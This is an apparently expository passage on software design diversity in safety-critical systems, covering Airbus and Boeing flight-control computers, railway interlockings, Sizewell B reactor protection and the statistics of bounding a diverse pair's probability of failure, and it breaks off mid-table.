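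Suppose a mistake in the ELAC's control program produces a wrong elevator command at a certain combination of speed and stick movement. The monitor program calculates a different value, so the computer disconnects. The second ELAC takes over, but it runs the same two programs on nearly the same inputs, so it probably disconnects too. The SECs can then take over, running programs that other people wrote to a different specification.

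The A320 therefore needs dissimilarity both within each computer and between the two types. Different control and monitor programs protect against a runaway, which could happen only if both programs were wrong at the same time and agreed within the threshold. The difference between ELACs and SECs protects against the loss of all five computers. The five computers use four software packages in total, although one could do the job.

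Unlike the versions in the university experiments, the ELAC and SEC programs don't solve exactly the same problem. The ELACs run the "normal" control laws, which use measurements of the aircraft's response to turn the pilot's stick movements into surface movements. The SECs have simpler "direct" laws, which move each surface in proportion to the stick. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris argue in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that this simplicity makes the SECs more robust. If everything electrical fails, the pilots can still move the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer through a mechanical linkage.

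### Keeping the computers different

Airbus kept the two types of computer on later aircraft, calling them primary and secondary. *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016) lists their processors.

| Aircraft | Primary computers | Secondary computers |
|---|---|---|
| A320 | 2 ELACs, Motorola 68010 | 3 SECs, Intel 80186 |
| A330/A340 | 3, Intel 80386 | 2, Intel 80286 |
| A340-500/600 | 3, Intel 486 | 3, SHARC |
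| A380 | 3, PowerPC 755 | 3, SHARC |

On the A330 and A340, the primary computers' control channel used assembly language and the monitor channel used PL/M, an early high-level language for Intel processors. A program generated much of this code from the specification, using a different translator for each channel. Programmers wrote the secondary computers' code by hand, in assembly language and Pascal.

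The A320's two types of flight control computer came from different manufacturers. Thomson-CSF made the ELAC, and SFENA made the SEC with Aerospatiale. The Thomson-CSF and SFENA businesses later became part of Thales, whose *Flight Control Systems and Computers* lists both types among its products. After the A320, Airbus set up its own group to make the computers, so it could no longer rely on different companies to keep the designs separate.

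The shrinking number of component suppliers caused a similar problem. Traverse and colleagues report that two teams choosing their electronic parts separately were increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore moved from what they call "random" dissimilarity to a managed kind, in which the teams agree to choose different components. Salako and Strigini's analysis favours this sort of shared influence because it pushes the two teams in different directions.

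### Boeing's single program

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers, each with three processing units called lanes. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes how the nine lanes check each other. All nine calculate the same control laws at the same time. Two lanes in a computer can shut out the third if its output is wrong. Each computer then passes on the middle value of its own command and those of the other two.

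The lanes calculate the same control laws on different hardware, although Bartley calls them identical. According to Palin, an engineer at the British company that supplied the computers, the program is written in Ada, and three different compilers translate it for three different processors. A defect in one compiler or processor should therefore affect only one lane in each computer, and the other two lanes can outvote it. But a mistake in the Ada program would be present in all nine lanes, so they would all produce the same wrong command.

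The 777's main protection against such a mistake lies outside the flight computers. The computers' commands go through four actuator control electronics units, which are mostly analogue. In "direct" mode these units bypass the flight computers and move the control surfaces according to the positions of the pilots' controls. Two of the spoiler panels and a backup control for the horizontal stabilizer work mechanically.

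Boeing originally planned a different design. Simon Pilgrim (2002), another of the supplier's engineers, recalled that there was to be a version of the program in each of C, Ada and PL/M. His colleague David Gillon (2002) wrote that three teams worked on the prototype and that the change to common code came very late.

Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, gives the engineering reasons for not using separately written versions of the 777's flight control software. In Boeing's experience, errors came most often from the basic requirements or the programmers' understanding of them. Close contact between system engineers and programmers reduces misunderstandings, and programmers can warn the engineers about the limits of the software while they are still writing the requirements. Separate versions would have required Boeing to keep the teams apart and lose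 this contact. Yeh also cites university research, including UCLA's landing-program experiment, as evidence that separately written versions can contain similar errors.

Other accounts suggest further reasons. Gillon attributed the change to "certain decisions out of the FAA", the US aviation regulator, but did not say what they were. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that Boeing had abandoned "a conservative development strategy" while hurrying to meet its delivery deadline, and that the key flight-control software arrived 11 months late. That strategy may well have been the use of three versions. These accounts are compatible with Yeh's, since a company short of time has more reason to drop a method whose benefits it doubts.

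### The argument between the two designs

The Karlsruhe and PODS reactor experiments support Yeh's premise, since most of the faults left in their programs came from the specification. His conclusion also depends on whether isolation creates more misunderstandings than the extra versions catch. Yeh gives no figures for this, and no experiment has measured it for a flight-control system.

Programmers working in isolation can still get help through a coordinating team of the kind Avizienis requires. Bishop adds that several teams examine a specification more thoroughly than one, which helps to find gaps and ambiguities. But he thinks they are unlikely to notice a requirement that is clear and consistent but wrong.

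Airbus also treated the requirements as a weak point, but it tried to make the specification precise enough to need less discussion. Its engineers specified the control laws in a graphical language in which every symbol has a formal definition. Most of the A320's software specification was a copy of the control-law specification, which removed a step where people could introduce errors. For the A340, engineers could fly a simulation of the specification before the flight code existed.

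Generating code automatically makes the two companies' designs more alike. Two translators can produce different programs from the same formal specification, much as two compilers do from Boeing's Ada code. But if both channels use the same part of the specification, a mistake in that part appears in both, just as a mistake in the Ada program appears in all nine lanes. The Airbus secondary computers protect better against such mistakes because they have a different and simpler specification.

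Littlewood and Strigini generally prefer different specifications and algorithms, which favours Airbus's approach, but they warned projects to look for side effects like the communication problem Yeh described. Boeing may also have had less need for a second program, because the 777 has a simple analogue path to the control surfaces.

### What the certification rules allow

The FAA's *AC 20-115D* and EASA's *AMC 20-115D*, the American and European regulators' guidance on airborne software, refer developers to the industry standard DO-178C. It sets objectives for planning, writing and verifying software. The objectives are strictest at level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic.

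DO-178C recognizes "multiple-version dissimilar software" but gives limited credit for it. Developers normally add the extra versions after meeting all the usual verification objectives, because nobody can generally measure how dissimilar two programs are. The standard lets them verify each version less thoroughly if they show that they would still detect errors just as well and that the aircraft can tolerate losing the function when the versions disagree.

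ARP4754A, a related guideline for whole systems, gives clearer credit. If two independently developed parts would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, the developer may build one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. In all these cases the credit reduces the work required. DO-178C does not assign a failure probability to any software level, so a developer has no basis in the rules for multiplying two such probabilities.

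These rules may help explain Boeing's decision. If the FAA would not accept less verification of each version, three programs would have needed three full sets of checks. Gillon's remark is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

Airbus developed its flight-control system to level A and added dissimilarity as an extra, not as a way to reduce its work. Traverse and colleagues write that the rules do not clearly require a system to tolerate design faults unless the developer wants to reduce its assurance effort. Briere and colleagues call dissimilarity "an additional precaution". They calculated failure probabilities only for physical faults, such as broken components, and assessed design faults qualitatively. The last-resort backup was also an extra, and slides by Traverse (2004) give it "no credit for certification".

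The Airbus safety case therefore never relied on the independence assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment refuted. Certifying the aircraft also did not require anyone to establish how much the dissimilar programs improved safety.

### The A330 upset near Learmonth

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 cruising off Western Australia suddenly pitched nose-down. The crew recovered within seconds, but the aircraft had dropped 650 feet, and a smaller pitch-down followed. More than 100 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth. Cousot (2009) reproduces an early statement in which Australian investigators identified one of the aircraft's three air data and inertial reference units as the likely origin. The unit was sending random spikes in its data.

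The aircraft had three such units, so one faulty unit should not have caused a problem. In their final report, the investigators traced the pitch-down to how the primary computers processed angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The computers normally averaged two of the three readings. When one of the two jumped, they used the previous average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current readings. If another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers included it in the calculation. They then responded as if the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down.

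The control and monitor channels had different programs, but the elevators moved, so the monitor cannot have rejected the command. Both channels followed the same defective rule, and adding versions cannot mask a mistake in the specification. The secondary computers did not use the rule, but they take over only when the primary computers disconnect. Airbus later changed the rule.

Dissimilarity could have helped if it had extended to the rule. For example, a second method could have estimated the angle of attack from speed, weight and acceleration and rejected an impossible reading. Airbus computers already did something similar for pitch rate, checking it against accelerometers when only one unit could supply it.

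### Three computers lost at Taipei

The A330's comparison of control and monitor channels caused a different problem on 14 June 2020, when a China Airlines A330 landed on a wet runway at Taipei's Songshan airport. All three primary computers disconnected around touchdown, and the aircraft lost its ground spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

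According to Taiwan's investigators, no computer had broken down. The control and monitor channels run on separate clocks, and at touchdown they were unusually far out of step. The software was then switching from its flight laws to its ground laws while the pilot was moving the rudder pedals, so the two channels calculated different rudder commands. The difference exceeded the threshold in all three computers.

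The channels therefore disagreed because of timing, not because either had calculated wrongly. Each of the three primary computers reacted as its designers intended, but all three faced the same conditions, so they offered no redundancy. The secondary computers kept the aircraft controllable, as a second type is meant to do. Their simplicity makes them robust, but it also meant they could not replace the lost braking functions. Comparing channels can make healthy computers shut down together, and designers have to weigh that risk against the runaways it prevents.

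### What the service record shows

Traverse and colleagues report that Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours by 2006. They describe two flights on which having different types of computer helped. On an A320, both ELACs failed when the air conditioning broke down and the temperature rose, because a component in some ELACs did not meet its specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure in a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers. In both cases the secondary computers were still available.

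These cases are good evidence for using different hardware but provide little evidence about using different programs, since neither involved a programming mistake. Boeing's design, with its three kinds of processor and a separate analogue path, is also meant to survive faults of this kind.

Investigators have not publicly traced any crash of an Airbus fly-by-wire airliner to coincident faults in its flight-control programs. If no such failure occurred in those 40 million flight hours, and the hours were representative of later flying, the failure rate is below about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence. That bound is impressively low for software, but it is 75 times the 10⁻⁹ per hour that regulators expect for catastrophic failures. The calculation also pools several aircraft types and many software versions, whereas a new version has no record of its own.

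The accident record also cannot separate the effect of dissimilarity from that of careful development. Airbus used both on every aircraft, so none provides a comparison with level A software and a single program. The 777 comes closest, and investigators have not traced any crash of that aircraft to its common flight-control program. Catastrophic failures are so rare under both designs that accident statistics cannot detect a difference between them.

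An aircraft that has had no such crash may still contain dangerous faults. The FAA issued three directives on deficiencies in the Boeing 787's flight-control software that "could prevent continued safe flight and landing". One required airlines to install new software, and another changed the flight manual to tell crews to avoid abrupt control movements. A count of such crashes would leave out these faults, and also Learmonth, where everybody survived.

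Littlewood and colleagues cite an analysis of FAA records that tentatively estimated the failure rate of avionics software at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ per hour for systems whose failures had led to directives, and much lower for systems without such failures. The analyst found trustworthy data extremely difficult to obtain. The most useful figures for judging dissimilar programs would be how often a monitor channel has stopped a wrong command caused by a software fault and how often it has disconnected a healthy computer, but manufacturers rarely publish such data.

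## Diverse channels in railway signalling and nuclear protection

Railway and nuclear engineers can build safe systems from just two dissimilar channels because a train can stop and a reactor can shut down. The best-known railway designs compare two programs that work from the same information. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, the designers instead backed up a large program with a system that contains no software.

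### When red is safe

A railway interlocking stops signallers from setting up conflicting train movements. The basic rule, given in *Railway Interlockings* (Bădău, 2022), is that a signal may let a train proceed only after all the points (movable rails that direct the train) along its route are in the right position and locked. Interlockings have enforced this rule with levers, relays and now computers, and the safety principles have mostly stayed the same for a century and a half.

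The Swedish company Ericsson used two programs in the computer-based interlocking that it installed at Gothenburg in 1978. Separate teams wrote the programs for the same functions, and the system compared their results. If the results differed, the signals turned red. For safety, the pair was therefore a 1-out-of-2 system, which would fail dangerously only if both programs wrongly cleared the same signal.

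Bishop thinks railway interlocking suits N-version programming for two reasons. The requirements are well established, so the teams are less likely to share a mistake from the specification. The data are on-or-off values, such as whether a signal is on, so rounding cannot make two correct programs disagree.

Correct programs can make different choices. When two trains need the same stretch of track, holding either one is equally safe. If one program holds the first train and the other holds the second, their outputs differ at both signals when compared, and neither train moves. Bishop proposes making the programs agree on key decisions before acting, although this restricts how differently the teams can design them.

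However, on-or-off outputs can hide coincident failures. Two programs that miscalculate a number will often get different wrong numbers, which a comparison can detect. But if a signal should be red and both programs get it wrong, both output "clear" and the comparison finds no disagreement, even if their mistakes are unrelated. An interlocking of this kind therefore has no protection against coincident failures on the same signal.

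When two channels disagree, the interlocking can stop working and leave its signals at red. Staff may then have to authorize trains by radio or hand signal, without the equipment that normally prevents conflicting movements, so disagreements that happen too often also create risk.

### Checking a complex program with simple rules

Alcatel Austria, the country's main supplier of railway signalling, began developing an electronic interlocking called Elektra in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes its two channels, which have diverse designs. One handles the signallers' requests and works out the commands for the points and signals. The other, known as a "safety bag", checks each command against rules taken from the railway's safety regulations, and a command takes effect only if it passes. The developers used a conventional programming language for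 the first channel and a rule-based one for the second.

Suppose a signaller requests a route from a platform to the main line. The first channel accepts the request, moves several sets of points, waits for confirmation of each one's position, locks them, clears the signal and releases the points in turn as the train passes. The safety bag needs much less information. When the first channel tries to clear the signal, the safety bag checks that the points are locked in the right positions and that no conflicting route is set. If the points are not yet locked because of a mistake in the first channel's sequence, the safety bag refuses the command and the signal stays red.

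The safety bag is simpler than a second full program, so its developers can check it more thoroughly. It also works from a different description of the problem, which lists what must never happen and leaves out how to run the station. If the first channel's team misreads the requirements for releasing points, the safety bag's rules are therefore less likely to contain the same mistake. But both channels depend on the same reports from the track. If a sensor reports an occupied section as empty, the first channel may send a train into it, and the safety bag will approve the command.

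Littlewood and colleagues cite Elektra in their 2001 review as an example of software that keeps a main program's commands within safe limits. They point out that, as with a second version, one must ask how likely the checker is to fail when the main program fails. For example, if the first channel issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours and the safety bag misses one in a hundred of these, the system issues an unsafe command once in a million hours.

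The figure of one in a hundred has to be estimated from the unsafe commands that the first channel actually issues. Testers could invent thousands of unsafe commands and find that the safety bag stops 99.9% of them, but many of these would be obvious ones that the first channel would never issue. Its real mistakes are more likely to occur in unusual situations, such as a signaller cancelling a route just as a train enters it. The people who write the safety bag's rules may overlook those situations too. This is the Eckhardt–Lee argument about difficult demands, applied to a program and its checker.

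Elektra also runs three copies of its computers at once, which keeps trains running when hardware breaks down. With only one computer per channel, a two-channel system would stop whenever either computer failed. If each computer were out of service 0.1% of the time, the interlocking would be unavailable about 0.2% of the time, or 17 hours a year. If each channel instead had three computers and needed two, and breakdowns were independent, this would fall to about three minutes a year.

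### What the railway standard recommends

The European standard for railway software was EN 50128 until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. Both grade techniques by safety integrity level, with level 4 for the most critical functions. EN 50128 recommended diverse programming at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommended it at levels 3 and 4. It recommended the safety bag at all four levels.

Neither technique was compulsory. EN 50128 listed approved combinations of techniques for levels 3 and 4, and developers could choose a combination that didn't include diverse programming. Like the aviation standard DO-178C, it assigned no failure probability to diversity, so it gave suppliers no basis for multiplying the failure rates of two programs.

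### Sizewell B

A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow. When they show that something has gone wrong, it shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it. Sizewell B has two such systems, and either can trip the reactor.

| | Primary system | Secondary system |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Software, about 100,000 lines | Hard-wired electronics, no software |
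| Faults covered | All those the plant's design allows for | The more frequent ones |
| Redundancy | Four channels, any two of which can trip the reactor | The same |
| Required pfd | 10⁻⁴ at first, later 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |

The primary system is so large because it does much more than trip the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that it also tests its own hardware extensively and manages its redundant parts to keep itself available as much of the time as possible. The software was so large that nobody thought it plausible to claim it was entirely correct. The secondary system does far less and is far simpler, which later led Littlewood and Rushby to ask what an assessor could claim if such a system might contain no design faults.

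The four channels of the primary system run identical software, so protection against programming mistakes has to come from the secondary system. The secondary system covers only some faults, which the energy minister Michael Spicer described in a parliamentary answer as "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). This can be enough because the rarer faults have less need of a second system. With a pfd of 10⁻³, the primary system alone would fail to trip the reactor once in a thousand years for a fault that requires a trip every year, but only once in ten million years for a fault that requires one every 10,000 years.

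How much the second system helps depends on how often the two fail together. If their failures were independent, both would fail on a demand with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, so the reactor would fail to trip after the common fault once in ten million years. Without that assumption, it is only safe to say that they fail together no more often than the better system fails, which gives an upper limit of 10⁻⁴, or once in 10,000 years. Assuming independence therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of 1,000.

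### The argument over the primary system

The operator, Nuclear Electric, had to convince the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate that the software was good enough. In a 1991 answer recorded in Hansard under *Sizewell B*, another minister said that the inspectorate would not let the system operate until the company had made an acceptable safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe.

*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an advisory committee's study group, described what the inspectorate wanted. The inspectorate had concluded that nobody could predict a program's reliability by analysing it, and that no test had yet proved good enough to establish it. It therefore used a "special case procedure", which called for several separate lines of evidence, including accepted international standards, a correct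 specification that could be traced through the design, checks by people outside the development team, and an assessment of the finished product by independent experts. For Sizewell B, the purchaser put about as much effort into that assessment as the developer had put into its own work.

The Independent reported on an open letter in which the British Computer Society's task force on safety-critical software told the inspectorate that it was "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The task force wanted the hard-wired secondary system upgraded. This would have addressed the weak point in the design, because only the software protects against the rarer faults. The 1998 report did not discuss the letter in its conclusions, but it gave future designers similar advice, to avoid unnecessary functions and isolate the most critical ones from everything else.

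Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review states that the primary system originally needed a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The inspectorate accepted 10⁻³ after a study of the plant's overall risk showed that the risk would still be tolerable at that figure. This fits the regulator's general approach, described in the 1998 report by Littlewood and colleagues, that an operator should find the lowest reliability the plant can tolerate and then aim to demonstrate something better, as a margin for uncertainty.

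The final version of the Sizewell B software went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³, according to Bishop and Povyakalo's *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020). The testers had only one of the system's four channels, according to their *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (2022). That was enough to test the program, since all four channels run the same software. The 2001 review is less clear about the amount of testing. It explains that a pfd of 10⁻³ requires about 4,600 tests without a failure for 99% confidence and that 10⁻⁴ requires 46,000, then adds that "such a test" was completed for Sizewell B, which could mean either.

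The regulator probably did not base its decision on those 5,000 demands. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes an earlier programme of tests, planned for the second half of 1992. According to the 1998 report, the assessors agreed on 10⁻³ after considering the development process, analysis of the software and this kind of testing. Others thought that a large set of simulated demands, representative of real ones, would have justified more confidence in the same figure. The report found no objective way to decide whether the extra confidence was necessary.

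The disagreement was partly about time and money. Each test took about five minutes, so running 5,000 tests continuously takes 17 days, and running 46,000 takes more than five months. The 1998 report called Sizewell B's software very expensive for the "rather modest" reliability that the regulator accepted.

### Britain's limits on reliability claims

British nuclear engineers had long declined to claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻⁵ for a system with identical redundant channels. However reliable each channel was, something could always disable all of them at once. In 1991 the inspectorate set a stricter limit of 10⁻⁴ for software, and allowed that claim only for software that fully met the special case procedure. It judged that nobody had a practicable way to demonstrate 10⁻⁵ for software.

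An operator that needs a pfd below 10⁻⁴ has to add a different system. The 1998 report warns against simply adding another program and multiplying the two pfds. It calls claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they assume that two software systems fail independently. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that software diversity improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. Two programs that each have a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would then support a claim of about 10⁻⁵, whereas multiplying gives 10⁻⁸.

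The report bases this rule on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which the average pair of versions failed 54 times less often than the average single version. The rule therefore assumes a smaller improvement than that average, but it does not guarantee any improvement, since some pairs were no more reliable than a single version.

The report allows the claim for a simple hard-wired back-up to rest on its extreme simplicity instead of on statistical independence, because such simplicity can give some confidence that a system has no design faults of certain kinds.

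The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over the inspectorate's work in 2011, has continued to refer to the limit when assessing newer designs. When Westinghouse proposed its AP1000 reactor for Britain, the company's risk assessment used a probability of about 10⁻⁵ for common failure of the protection system's software. ONR pointed out that this was below its 10⁻⁴ cut-off for computer-based safety systems, and asked whether the plant could tolerate a higher probability.

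ONR also expects more testing than Sizewell B had. For the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), a French design, EDF and AREVA offered 5,000 tests on the real equipment and suggested investigating 50,000 on a simulator as research. ONR's *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02* records that the regulator still expected 50,000. By 2017 the plan for the EPRs at Hinkley Point C in south-west England was to run 50,000 tests on the final software, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If none fails, the results will support a claim of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence. The university's researchers helped develop the method, so they have an interest in its success, but ONR now includes it in its guidance.

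Besides the test results, British operators must show what ONR calls "production excellence", meaning that the supplier followed the relevant standards for hardware and software. The tests are part of a second requirement, for independent measures that build confidence in the finished system. Regulators want both because good development does not show how reliable a particular program is, and the value of testing depends on how well the simulated demands match real ones.

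Like Sizewell B, Hinkley Point C has a software-based protection system, which ONR (2024) calls "large and complex", and a back-up that doesn't use computers. The back-up comes from a different supplier, TechnicAtome, and was going through factory tests at the time of ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 53101* (2024), which describes it as a "non-computerised safety system". During the assessment of the EPR design, regulators also asked for evidence for the reliability figures of the different systems, both separately and in combination (ONR, *GI-UKEPR-CI-01 close-out*).

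Building a back-up without software is harder than it used to be, because many electronic systems now use chips that engineers configure by writing code. In *Computer Based Safety Systems*, the regulator ONR tells its inspectors to assess such systems in the same way as software. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the limit on software by moving the same logic from a processor to a programmable chip.

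### The American approach

Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy has been to assume that a design mistake disables every channel of a digital protection system at once, and to ask whether the plant would survive. The applicant checks this for each accident the plant must withstand, using realistic rather than worst-case assumptions about everything else. If the mistake would disable a safety function, some diverse means must perform that function or an equivalent one. Operators must also have displays and manual controls in the main control room that do not depend on the digital system.

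This approach does not require a figure for the software's reliability. It also cannot rely on a claim that two programs fail independently, because the analysis assumes the common failure.

In May 2023 the Commission relaxed the policy. Applicants may now use risk estimates to show that measures other than diversity are enough, and in some cases that the plant needs no automatic diverse back-up. They must still identify the possible common failures and explain how the plant deals with them. The Commission's staff added the change to their review guidance in May 2024, in the ninth revision of Branch Technical Position 7-19. An executive order of May 2025 gave the Commission 18 months to revise its regulations and guidance as a whole.

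The change brings the American rules closer to the British ones, because an applicant who argues from risk needs some estimate of how often the software fails. That estimate is hard to obtain, which is why the British claim limits exist. The risk argument is safer if the software contributes little to the risk, for example where the accident is very rare or operators have plenty of time to act by hand.

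### How the two industries differ

| | Railway interlocking | Reactor protection |
|---|---|---|
| How often a demand arises | With every train movement | Perhaps once a year or less |
| Safe state | Signals at red | Reactor shut down and cooled |
| Typical diversity | Two programs, or a program and a rule checker | Different measurements or technology |
| Main evidence | Development process, experience in service | Development process, analysis, simulated demands |
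| Who makes the case | Supplier and railway | Plant operator or licence applicant |

A reactor goes on producing heat after a trip, whereas a stopped train needs nothing more from the interlocking. The figure of 10⁻³ for Sizewell B's primary system covers both tripping the reactor and keeping it safe afterwards. The system also has to avoid false alarms, because a needless trip puts stress on the plant. This is one reason the designers did not let a single one of the four channels trip the reactor on its own.

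Railway engineers mostly have only one way to detect where trains are, so both channels use the same information. Bishop therefore recommends diverse programs for interlocking, where functional diversity is not a real option. Nuclear engineers have more choice, since many accidents show up in several measurements and a reactor has more than one way to shut down. In Canada's CANDU reactors, two diverse computer systems control separate shutdown mechanisms. If either mechanism alone can shut down the reactor, the computers need no voter and a defect in one mechanism does not affect the other. But both systems still depend on software, so the British rules would not let an operator multiply their failure probabilities.

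At Darlington, a CANDU station in Ontario, the operator could not get approval to change the protection software after it entered service, because it was not feasible to show that a change would preserve the software's reliability. Any plant with two programs has to maintain a safety case for both for decades.

In both industries, those who want to use the equipment must make the case that it is safe, but they have to prove different things. Railway suppliers mainly show that they followed the practices for the required integrity level, and independent assessors check this. British nuclear operators must also justify a failure probability and show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth. The 1998 report found that a safety case from one British industry might not satisfy another's regulator.

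Operating experience can support a railway safety case much sooner than a nuclear one. An interlocking that handles 1,000 train movements a day handles 365,000 a year, although most are routine and provide little evidence about unusual situations. A reactor that needs to trip once a year places only 40 demands on its protection system in 40 years. Even if that system had a pfd of 10⁻², ten times worse than Sizewell B's requirement, it would have about a two-in-three chance of handling all 40 without a failure.

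## Measuring the reliability of one particular pair

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models give averages over possible pairs, but a regulator who licenses two particular channels needs to know more than that. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which adding a second version only halves the mean pfd, from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, but lets a buyer be 99% sure of a pfd no worse than 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻². This could happen if the better versions all failed on the same demands while the extra faults in the worse versions affected different ones, so that a second version helped mainly when the first was one of the worse ones.

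### Two finished versions

Once two versions exist, their faults are fixed and only the next demand is random. Let a(x) be 1 if version A fails on demand x and 0 if it succeeds, and define b(x) in the same way for version B. If Q(x) is the probability of demand x, then

pfd(AB) = sum of Q(x) × a(x) × b(x) = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(a, b)

The formula looks like Littlewood and Miller's, but their difficulty functions can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a and b describe what two real programs do.

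In the boiler example, versions A, B and C each had a pfd of 0.001. The covariance is 0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.000999 for A and B, which fail on the same demand, and −0.000001 for A and C, which never fail together. An assessor who knew only the three separate pfds could not distinguish these pairs.

Two versions cannot fail together more often than either one fails, and they may never fail together. The channels' individual pfds therefore show only that the pair is at least as reliable as its better channel.

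### The cost of testing the pair

Testers can avoid the question of dependence by treating the pair as a single system and running it on realistic demands. If its pfd is p, it handles n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the pfd is below p, the testers need enough demands to bring this probability down to 1%:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

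Demonstrating a pfd of 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000. At the five minutes per test that Sizewell B's software needed, 10⁻⁵ would take more than four years of continuous testing and 10⁻⁶ would take about 44.

Similar arithmetic applies to software in continuous control. To be 99% confident that the mean time to failure is at least 10,000 hours (a little over a year), testers need about 46,000 hours (more than five years) of operation without a failure.

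### Why testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹ per hour

The regulators' target for catastrophic failures in airliners, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is far stricter. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years. Testers need about three failures to distinguish this system reliably from one ten times worse, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

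Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs from which earlier experimenters had removed faults one by one, and projected how many more would have to be removed. Even if the programs processed only one input a minute in use and tests ran a thousand times faster, finding the last of those faults would take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

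Multiversion software seems to avoid this problem, because each version needs only moderate reliability. Suppose three versions each fail on one execution in a million, run once a second and take a majority vote. If their failures were independent, the system would fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. If the three always failed together, the probability would be 0.0036, over 300,000 times higher. The system's reliability therefore depends on how often two versions fail together. Because the formula for the system doesn't multiply that probability by another small number, it has to be as low as the target for the whole system, and confirming it takes as long as confirming the target itself.

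A long test with no coincident failures is weak evidence that two versions fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but in the example they do so once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. Anyone who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of coincident failure by a factor of 1,000.

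A better model of dependence would not solve the problem, because someone would have to check it at these very low failure rates. An experiment can refute a model, as Knight and Leveson's did, but it cannot confirm one for software too reliable to fail during the experiment.

The argument is about what anyone can measure before a system enters service. Some software may well be that reliable, and evidence other than testing may give good reason to think so. Butler and Finelli accepted that engineers would keep using several versions in critical systems. But they said that the choice between this and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, would have to rest on extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning".

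### Dividing the demands into classes

An assessor who knows how each channel performs on different classes of demand can set a tighter upper limit on the pair's pfd than the two overall pfds give. Within each class, the pair fails no more often than the channel that is better at that class. Peter Popov, Lorenzo Strigini and their co-authors studied such limits in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems* (2003).

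Suppose that two reactor protection channels each have a pfd of about 0.001.

| Demand class | Probability | Channel A's pfd | Channel B's pfd | Most the class can add to the pair's pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Start-up | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
| Maintenance | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The last column adds up to about 0.00011, so the pair's pfd is at most about a ninth of the 0.001 limit calculated from the overall figures. The limit is lower because the channels are weak in different classes. If B had the same pfd as A in every class, the limit would still be 0.001.

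Multiplying the two pfds within each class gives a much lower figure, about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use this kind of sum as a claim limit, the lowest pfd anyone may claim. They expect two channels to fail together more often than chance predicts even within a class, since demands of the same kind tend to cause both teams the same problems. This expectation is about typical pairs, and a particular pair can do better, as versions A and C of the boiler software do.

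Class-by-class figures require a lot of testing. The upper limit above depends on A's pfd in normal running, B's in start-up and A's in maintenance. Establishing each with 99% confidence would take about 97,000 tests in total, whereas testing the pair directly for a pfd of 0.00011 takes about 42,000. The method is more attractive when the channels are existing products with long operating records.

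The figures are easier to get for hardware, because engineers can work out which pumps, valves and sensors each class of demand requires. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014), in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*, use this information for a pair like Sizewell B's, in which only one channel contains software. They assume that the assessor has the software's overall pfd but does not know which demands it fails on. In the worst case, the software fails on the demands where the other channel is weakest. Suppose the software has a pfd of 0.0001, and ignore hardware breakdowns in its channel.

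| Demand class | Probability | Hardware channel's pfd | Software failures in the worst case | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe earthquake | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 (every demand) | 0.000005 |
| Loss of grid power | 0.04995 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00000005 |
| Other faults | 0.95 | 0.0001 | none left | 0 |

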